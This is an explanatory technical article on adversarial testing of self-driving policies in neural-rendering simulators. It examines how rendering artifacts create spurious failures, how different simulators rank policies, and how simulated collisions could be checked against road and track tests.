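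Choosing paths by geometry can reduce the share of spurious failures. In the first example, suppose the program selects the 100 paths that come closest to the ego vehicle before rendering anything, and that these include all 5 real failures. If artifacts cause failures on 1% of these paths, the tester finds 5 real failures and 1 spurious one. But artifacts are more common when the attacker is close or shows a side that the recording didn't capture. If all 10 artifact failures are among the 100 selected paths, two thirds of the failures are spurious, as before.

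A geometric search also misses some real weaknesses. If a policy fails to recognise a particular van from one angle, the van may be dangerous on a path that passes the ego vehicle at a normal distance. Only a search that uses the policy's response to the images would target such a path.

Challenger's search doesn't use the images or any policy, so it can't select an attack because it exploits a quirk of one network. HUGSIM and the method of Geng and colleagues use the images indirectly, because their attacks depend on where the policy has driven. If a smear on the rendered road makes the ego vehicle drift left in the first run of Geng and colleagues' method, the program aims the attack at the drifting vehicle. AdvSim was more exposed to such quirks because it tested the driving system on every candidate path.

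### Gradients and images no camera would record

Sampling finds a rendering artifact only if one of the sampled paths contains it. Optimising through the renderer follows the direction in which the policy's output changes fastest, even if a real camera could not record the resulting change in the images. It may therefore lead directly to an artifact.

Gradients help more when there are more values to adjust. Suppose a program can change *n* colour values by a small amount *ε* each, and each value has the same small influence *w* on the steering, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Random changes partly cancel out, so they shift the steering by only about *εw*√*n*. With gradients, the program can choose the right sign for each change, so the changes add up to *εwn*, which is √*n* times as much. For the five million values of one hydrant, √*n* is more than 2,000. Real policies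 are not this simple, but the calculation helps to explain why random textures left the deviation almost unchanged on two of the three CARLA routes, while gradients roughly doubled or tripled it in the NeRF scene. The researchers found it critical to use coarse colour grids for the objects, because fine ones can cause aliasing, false patterns that appear when detail is smaller than a pixel.

A trajectory has far fewer adjustable values. If six numbers describe it, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2.4, so optimising only the path leaves much less room for hidden patterns. Some risk remains, because the image can change abruptly from a clean car to a blurred one when the attacking car turns to show a side that the log never captured. If the blur confuses the policy, the optimiser may follow the gradient to that heading.

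The available evidence doesn't show how large the effect of gradients is. On the right turn, the only route where random textures had a clear effect, they kept 21% of their extra deviation when transferred to CARLA, while the gradient attacks kept 28%. The gradient attacks therefore transferred no worse than the random textures, at least when only the background changed. A test with real, repainted cars would be more informative, but the researchers thought attack objects with complex shapes would be difficult to manufacture and used a flat square instead.

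### What plausibility terms and repeat tests can remove

The plausibility terms in these methods apply to the attacker's motion. The probability *p* and the jerk penalty in Geng and colleagues' score make impossible swerves less likely, as does Challenger's diffusion model. HUGSIM's filter rejects curves that a car could not drive, and its collision term stops the attacker from driving through other traffic. Challenger's check of the human path removes crashes that nobody could have avoided. None of these terms detects a bad image, so a car that changes lane gently, at a normal speed and with a high probability, can still be rendered with a smeared rear.

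A tester could add a term for image quality to each path's score. One simple version would lower the score more the smaller the fraction of the attacker's visible surface that the log recorded, and the closer the attacker comes relative to the recording camera's distance. The search would then favour attacks that the simulator can render well. It would also avoid some of the most dangerous manoeuvres, such as an oncoming car turning across the centre line, unless the tester replaces the attacker with a model photographed from all sides, as HUGSIM does.

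Repeating a test with small changes after the search can remove errors that a scoring term misses. The tester can move the attacker 10 cm, change its colour or swap in another car of the same size. If the policy crashes because it brakes too late, it should still crash after any of these changes. A crash that happens only with a particular car at a particular spot is suspect, but it could still reveal a real weakness, because a policy can be just as oversensitive to real images.

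This helps more if the errors change too. In the example with 5 real and 10 spurious failures, suppose 90% of the real failures and 20% of the spurious ones recur in the repeat test. On average, 4.5 real and 2 spurious failures remain, so the spurious share falls from 67% to 31%. If 60% of the spurious ones recur, for example because both versions show the same badly reconstructed street, 6 remain and the spurious share is still 57%.

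Repeating the drive also corrects the exaggerated score of a single worst path. If the new rendering error is independent of the old one, it averages zero, and the measured effect falls on average from 7.25 m to the real 5.8 m. The tester should therefore report the result of the repeat, not the score from the search. The repeat must use something that changes the errors, such as a new reconstruction of the scene, because running the same path through the same model would reproduce the same images and the same exaggerated score.

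Retesting only the failures would miss any paths on which an artifact made the policy brake in time, because those paths are among the 985 that the search rejected. To find them, the tester would also have to repeat a sample of the passes, preferably those in which the attacker came closest.

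## Comparing simulators with each other and with road driving

Rerunning a failed test in a second simulator changes nearly all of the rendering errors. If a policy crashes on a trajectory in one simulator but not in the other, at least one result is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If the policy crashes in both, a rendering artifact is a less likely cause, unless both renderers fail in the same way, for example on a side of the attacking car that no camera recorded.

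Developers check simulators in two ways. They can keep the drive the same and change only the renderer, which requires no vehicle and works even for trajectories that nobody has driven. They can also run the same policy in a simulator and on the road and compare the outcomes. Only road tests provide a true reference, but they mostly cover uneventful driving.

### One planner in four simulators

Li and colleagues ran UniAD in open loop on real images and on renderings of the same scenes from four simulators: their own DecoupleGS, plus HUGSIM, RealEngine and OASim, which is also based on neural rendering. The table gives the average distance between UniAD's plan and the human path, and the shortest time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the relative speed.

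| Images | Planning error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The network and scenes were the same throughout, so the renderers account for the differences. All four increased the planning error, by 8% to 51%, and shortened the time to collision. HUGSIM ranks second by planning error and third by time to collision, so the order of the simulators depends on the measure. Li and colleagues built one of the four simulators and tested only one planner this way, and a different renderer might affect another planner least.

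In closed loop, the driving score was 0.884 in DecoupleGS, 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine. A company that required a score of 0.7 would pass or fail the same software depending on the simulator it chose. A higher score doesn't show that a simulator is more accurate, though Li and colleagues count it in favour of DecoupleGS. A renderer that made every car unusually easy to detect would also raise the score. Nobody drove these scenes with a real car under the planner's control, so 0.682 could be the most accurate of the three.

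The scores do fall as the open-loop planning error rises, as they would if poor images made the planner drive worse. But three simulators are few, and simulators can differ in more than their images. In DecoupleGS, the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. Their speed follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a car's acceleration as

*a* = *a*ₘₐₓ [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*g*/*s*)²],  with *g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*a*ₘₐₓ*b*)).

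Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the driver's preferred speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap closes. The desired gap *g* depends on the gap at standstill *s*₀, the preferred time gap *T* and the comfortable braking rate *b*. Typical values are 15 m/s for *v*₀, 2 m for *s*₀, 1.5 s for *T*, 1.5 m/s² for *a*ₘₐₓ, 2 m/s² for *b* and 4 for *δ*. With these values, if a car follows the ego vehicle at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, and the ego vehicle has slowed to 5 m/s, the desired gap is 31 m and the car brakes at about 9 m/s². A car that only replays the log would not react by braking. Two simulators with identical images could therefore give different driving scores.

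Li and colleagues also tested UniAD and VAD at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest to the hardest, UniAD's driving score fell from 0.725 to 0.195 and VAD's from 0.680 to 0.120. UniAD scored higher than VAD at every level, whereas VAD with post-processing did better in NeuroNCAP. The hardest scenes combine more than 15 vehicles, darkness or glare, and cars that brake suddenly or cut in, so the drop cannot be attributed to the attacks alone. The score of 0.884 in the comparison of simulators is well above UniAD's 0.725 in the easiest scenes, so that comparison probably used different drives or a different policy.

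Removing parts of DecoupleGS one at a time had large effects on its own quality measures:

- Without compressed vehicle models, rendering slowed from 35.4 to 8.5 frames per second.
- Without the step that aligns vehicles with the map, their average distance from the nearest lane centre rose from 0.05 m to 0.48 m.
- Without relighting, the largest colour error on a vehicle rose from 6.8° to 48.5°. This is the angle between the rendered and the true colour, with red, green and blue as the three axes. Pure red and neutral grey are 55° apart.

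Li and colleagues did not run a planner on these reduced versions, so the results don't show which error would change a driving decision. The lane measure also has little to do with attacks, because a car that cuts in has to leave the centre of its lane.

### A reconstruction and a generator on the same drives

Measuring the effect of the renderer alone requires keeping the rest of the simulator fixed. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does this in NVIDIA's AlpaSim, keeping the traffic, the vehicle physics and the starting state of each scene the same and changing only the source of the camera images. The images come from either NuRec, NVIDIA's Gaussian-splatting reconstruction, or OmniDreams, a video generator that starts from one real image and produces the following frames from a text description and a simple drawing of the lanes and bounding boxes.

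Four policies drove 501 scenes of 20 seconds each with both renderers, and their ranking by combined collisions and road departures was the same with both. The best was a policy built from OmniDreams, followed by NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, then two, then one. NVIDIA takes this as direct evidence that OmniDreams can substitute for the real world when developers compare policies.

The evidence is weaker than that, because three of the four policies are the same network with fewer and fewer cameras, and their order was easy to predict. The fourth shares its origins with one of the simulators, although it also ranked first with NuRec.

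The argument also depends on NuRec being close to reality, which the experiment did not test. NVIDIA counted an incident only if the ego vehicle was within 4 m of the recorded path, a range in which it considers NuRec reliable. But 4 m is more than a lane's width, and in Kang and colleagues' lidar tests, a 3 m shift cut the vehicle detection score on NuRec's sweeps by almost half. NVIDIA makes AlpaSim, both renderers and all four policies, and has commercialised NuRec.

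The ranking may also be of little use for comparing frontal crashes. In a separate AlpaSim test on 574 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had collisions in 6.9% of scenes and the policy built from OmniDreams in 4.2%. Most were rear collisions, which occurred in 5.3% and 3.0% of scenes. Frontal collisions occurred in 1.0% and 0.9%, a difference of less than one scene.

To study realism away from the recorded path, NVIDIA let policies drive with each renderer, saved the ego vehicle's trajectories and replayed each one through both renderers. The researchers grouped the resulting videos by average distance from the recorded path and computed the Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video equivalent of FID, where lower is again better. The two renderers were comparable near the recorded path, but further away NuRec's FVD rose sharply while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

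Replaying the same trajectory through both renderers puts the camera in the same position in both videos, so any difference between them must come from the renderers. This avoids a problem with FID, which also rises when the camera is in an unusual position. But FVD measures only whether a video looks real, and a generator can produce a convincing street with the attacking car in slightly the wrong place. When NVIDIA switched to a faster version of OmniDreams' image decoder, the FVD nearly doubled, from 24.8 to 45.4, while a BEVFormer detector's score on the generated video fell only from 0.400 to 0.376. A large change in realism can therefore accompany a small change in detection, and the opposite may also happen.

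OmniDreams' videos become less realistic with time rather than with distance. In 20-second videos, its FVD rose from 95.5 over the first five seconds to 268.4 over the last five, so an attack near the end of a test would appear in much less realistic images than one at the start.

The generator also limits how quickly the policy can respond. OmniDreams produces four-camera video in blocks of 16 frames, about 533 milliseconds, and the ego vehicle and all actors must commit to their paths for a whole block. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 30 m/s get 16 m closer in that time. The delay hardly matters for following a lane, but in a late swerve it could cause a crash that a faster control loop would have avoided.

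### Seven policies in three simulators

*Lao Siji* compares seven policies on AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, a benchmark of 100 long routes through reconstructed scenes. The Lao Siji policy is a version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, trained further in AlpaSim. The other policies include AutoVLA, which builds on a vision-language model; WA-JEPA, which learns to predict how a scene develops; and py123d_garage, a TransFuser model that the organisers of NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge also trained in AlpaSim. The table converts all scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

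| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| openpilot | 37.7 | 18.2 | 11.2 |
| DrivoR | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| UniAD | 11.9 | 32.7 | 4.6 |

The rank correlation is 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.64 between HUGSIM and Odyssey, and 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. With seven policies, none is statistically significant. Much of the disagreement comes from openpilot, which often stalls. Without openpilot, the correlations are 0.89, 0.60 and 0.43, in the same order.

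The clearest case is WA-JEPA, which trails Lao Siji by 58 points in AlpaSim but matches it in HUGSIM. Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in AlpaSim, on scenes other than the test scenes, but none of the three policies had trained in HUGSIM. According to *Lao Siji*, the AlpaSim scores of the policies that had never trained there reflect the gap between their training images and the simulator as much as their driving skill. An engineer who had only the AlpaSim results could therefore judge a policy safer merely because it had trained in that simulator.

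Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the training also raised openpilot's score in HUGSIM from 18.2 to 46.0. The developers did not change the part of the network that interprets images, which left less room to adapt to AlpaSim's artifacts, though the later layers could still have learned to ignore them. The HUGSIM score improved because openpilot completed more of the route, 53.5% instead of 21.7%. Its no-collision score fell from 0.819 to 0.771, partly because a car that stands still rarely hits anything.

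Odyssey is not a neutral test either, because Lao Siji's training logs overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes and py123d_garage receives target points taken from the recorded route.

The software between the policy and the simulated car also affects the results. Lao Siji scored about 91 in AlpaSim with a layer of rules that sets the speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. When the developers passed the network's plans directly to AlpaSim's controller, the score fell to 78.5, level with py123d_garage. The car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes because the controller steered when a plan asked for more braking than the brakes could deliver. Removing the rule about the vehicle ahead and two minor rules raised at-fault frontal collisions from 15 to 76. All these runs used the same renderer.

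### Matching road events with simulations

Real drives provide a reference that a second simulator cannot. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 138 intersection events and 75 curve events from road tests of an end-to-end policy. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording, then the same policy drove for eight seconds in closed loop. The paper compared the simulated and real drives on the distance to the nearest other road user at the end of the ten seconds and the average distance from the lane centre.

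The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both, and 0.995 for the distance to other road users at intersections. Luo and colleagues describe the simulator only as an internal, state-of-the-art neural reconstruction system. Most of them work at NVIDIA, which develops such simulators. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they can't identify the simulator.

The aim was to estimate average road performance from fewer road tests, not to certify the simulator. If *F* is a measurement on the road, *G* its simulated counterpart and *G*′ the result of an additional simulation with no road counterpart, the estimate from *n* pairs and *k* additional simulations is

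(1/*n*) Σ(*F*ᵢ − *βG*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ *βG*′ⱼ.

The factor *β* sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose that *β* is 1, the average distance in the pairs is 9 m on the road and 11 m in simulation, and the additional simulations average 12.5 m. The estimate is 9 − 11 + 12.5 = 10.5 m. The pairs reveal that the simulator overstates distances by 2 m, and the formula removes this bias. With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate is

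(1/*n*) · (1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)) · Var(*F*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between road and simulation. For the distance at intersections, with 781 additional simulations, this reduced the variance by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with road tests alone would have taken 807 events instead of 138. A high correlation is not guaranteed, though. When Luo and colleagues tried the method on a walking robot, the simulated and real tracking errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the simulations barely helped.

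*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares policies instead of events. It reports that six versions of Xiaomi's own policy ranked in the same order in its generative simulator and in real-vehicle tests. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, probably negative because one side counts mistakes and the other awards points. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the correlation is about 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and 0.09 to 0.98 for braking. Xiaomi developed both the policy and the simulator. Hazardous lane changes and late braking are more relevant to attacks than lane keeping is, but they are not collisions.

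### From ordinary driving to near-collisions

Even a correlation of 0.995 leaves room for errors large enough to decide whether a car crashes. From the variance that Luo and colleagues report, the distance to the nearest road user at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 m between events. The part of this distance that the simulation cannot predict therefore has a standard deviation of 12 × √(1 − 0.995²), or about 1.2 m. An error of this size is harmless for the average distance, which was around 10 m, but it could turn a miss into a crash if the real car passed another with 50 cm to spare.

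The scene also accounts for part of the correlation. The simulation starts with every road user in its recorded place, so on a nearly empty road the nearest one will be far away in both versions, however the policy drives. The measure would therefore stay fairly well correlated even if the simulator gave the policy poor images.

Small differences have larger consequences near a collision. The ego vehicle in the earlier example needs 16 m to stop from 15 m/s. If an artifact delays detection of a stopped car by 0.2 seconds, the ego vehicle travels another 3 m before braking. In an ordinary drive where the policy would otherwise have started braking 40 m from the car, the vehicle stops with 21 m to spare instead of 24 m. In a near-collision where it would have started at 18 m, the same delay makes it hit the car at about 4 m/s.

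Other measurements support this. Luo and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results in simulated nuPlan drives without rendered images. The correlation was 0.79 for displacement error in scenes near long vehicles, but only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at intersections. This comparison is rough because the scene types differ. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving poorly, probably because policies do worse in rare or difficult moments. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain improved the correlation by 13% in CARLA. An average over ordinary driving includes few such moments, so a simulator can match that average well and still be wrong in most of them.

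The same limitation applies to the vehicle model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a check called offline replay error. The tester feeds the commands recorded in a real drive into the simulator and measures how far the simulated states drift from the real ones. The check uses no camera images, so the drift comes from the simulated motion alone. But a log of calm driving contains no emergency braking or swerves, so a small drift there is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate when a car slides in an adversarial test.

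Attacks also require the renderer to show close-range and unrecorded views. The road events in Luo and colleagues' test were ordinary enough to drive in public traffic, and the simulator rebuilt them with every vehicle starting on its real path. Agreement on these events does not test how well the simulator renders the views an attack produces.

### A correct ranking and a wrong crash rate

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's results in simulation and in reality. They also describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which measures how simulated and real performance correlate across several policies. Xiaomi's figures are correlations across policies, while Luo and colleagues' figures compare events under a single policy.

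The coefficient helps a developer judge which of two versions is better, but not how often either will crash, because adding the same number to every simulated result, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose that three policies would crash in 2%, 4% and 6% of a set of attacks on the road, and that rendering artifacts add eight percentage points to each. The simulated rates are then 10%, 12% and 14%. The ranking is right and the correlation is exactly 1, but artifacts cause four out of five of the best policy's simulated crashes. The best policy's crash rate is also only about 29% lower than the worst policy's in simulation, compared with two thirds lower on the road.

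A preserved ranking of policies is therefore little help in judging whether a particular simulated crash is realistic. The ranking can stay the same even when the renderer is faulty, if the artifacts affect all the policies about equally.

Road data could correct the failure rate if there were enough of it. Luo and colleagues' formula works for any average, including the share of events that end in a failure, and it does not require the simulator to be accurate. But the pairs must include failures. If a policy fails in 1% of events, 138 pairs contain one or two failures on average, and there is a 25% chance that they contain none. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and doesn't capture rare, severe outcomes. They also assume that the paired events are a random sample of the driving they want to assess, but events found by searching for attacks are deliberately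 non-random.

Even with an accurate renderer, the simulated rate would not transfer to real roads if the other cars don't behave like real ones. Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver in 31 of its 35 frontal collisions in AlpaSim for which the human's timing was known, by a median of two seconds. It had reached places that the recorded traffic had not yet cleared, and some real drivers in that traffic would have braked.

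### Repeating a simulated collision on a track

The most direct way to check a simulated collision is to restage it with physical vehicles. AdvSim, NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and Challenger report only simulated collisions and do not describe repeating any of them with a real car or a soft target. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues used a small remote-controlled car in the real world, but the attack was a coloured square, not a vehicle on a dangerous path.

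Such a repeat could use the soft dummy cars that test laboratories already use to check emergency braking. A tester could record an uneventful drive on the track, reconstruct it in the simulator, and add a model of the dummy built from photographs of all its sides. The policy would then face the same attack in the simulator and on the track, and the track runs would provide the missing measurement, the failure rate on real images during an attack. A dummy may not look quite like a car, but the comparison would still be fair because the dummy would look the same in both tests apart from rendering errors.

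The tester would have to choose collisions at random from those the simulator found, since the most spectacular ones may also contain the most artifacts. If all ten collisions in a sample recur on the track, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the simulated collisions are real. If all twenty in a sample of twenty recur, the figure is 86%. As with repeat tests in simulation, the sample should also include some tests that the policy passed.
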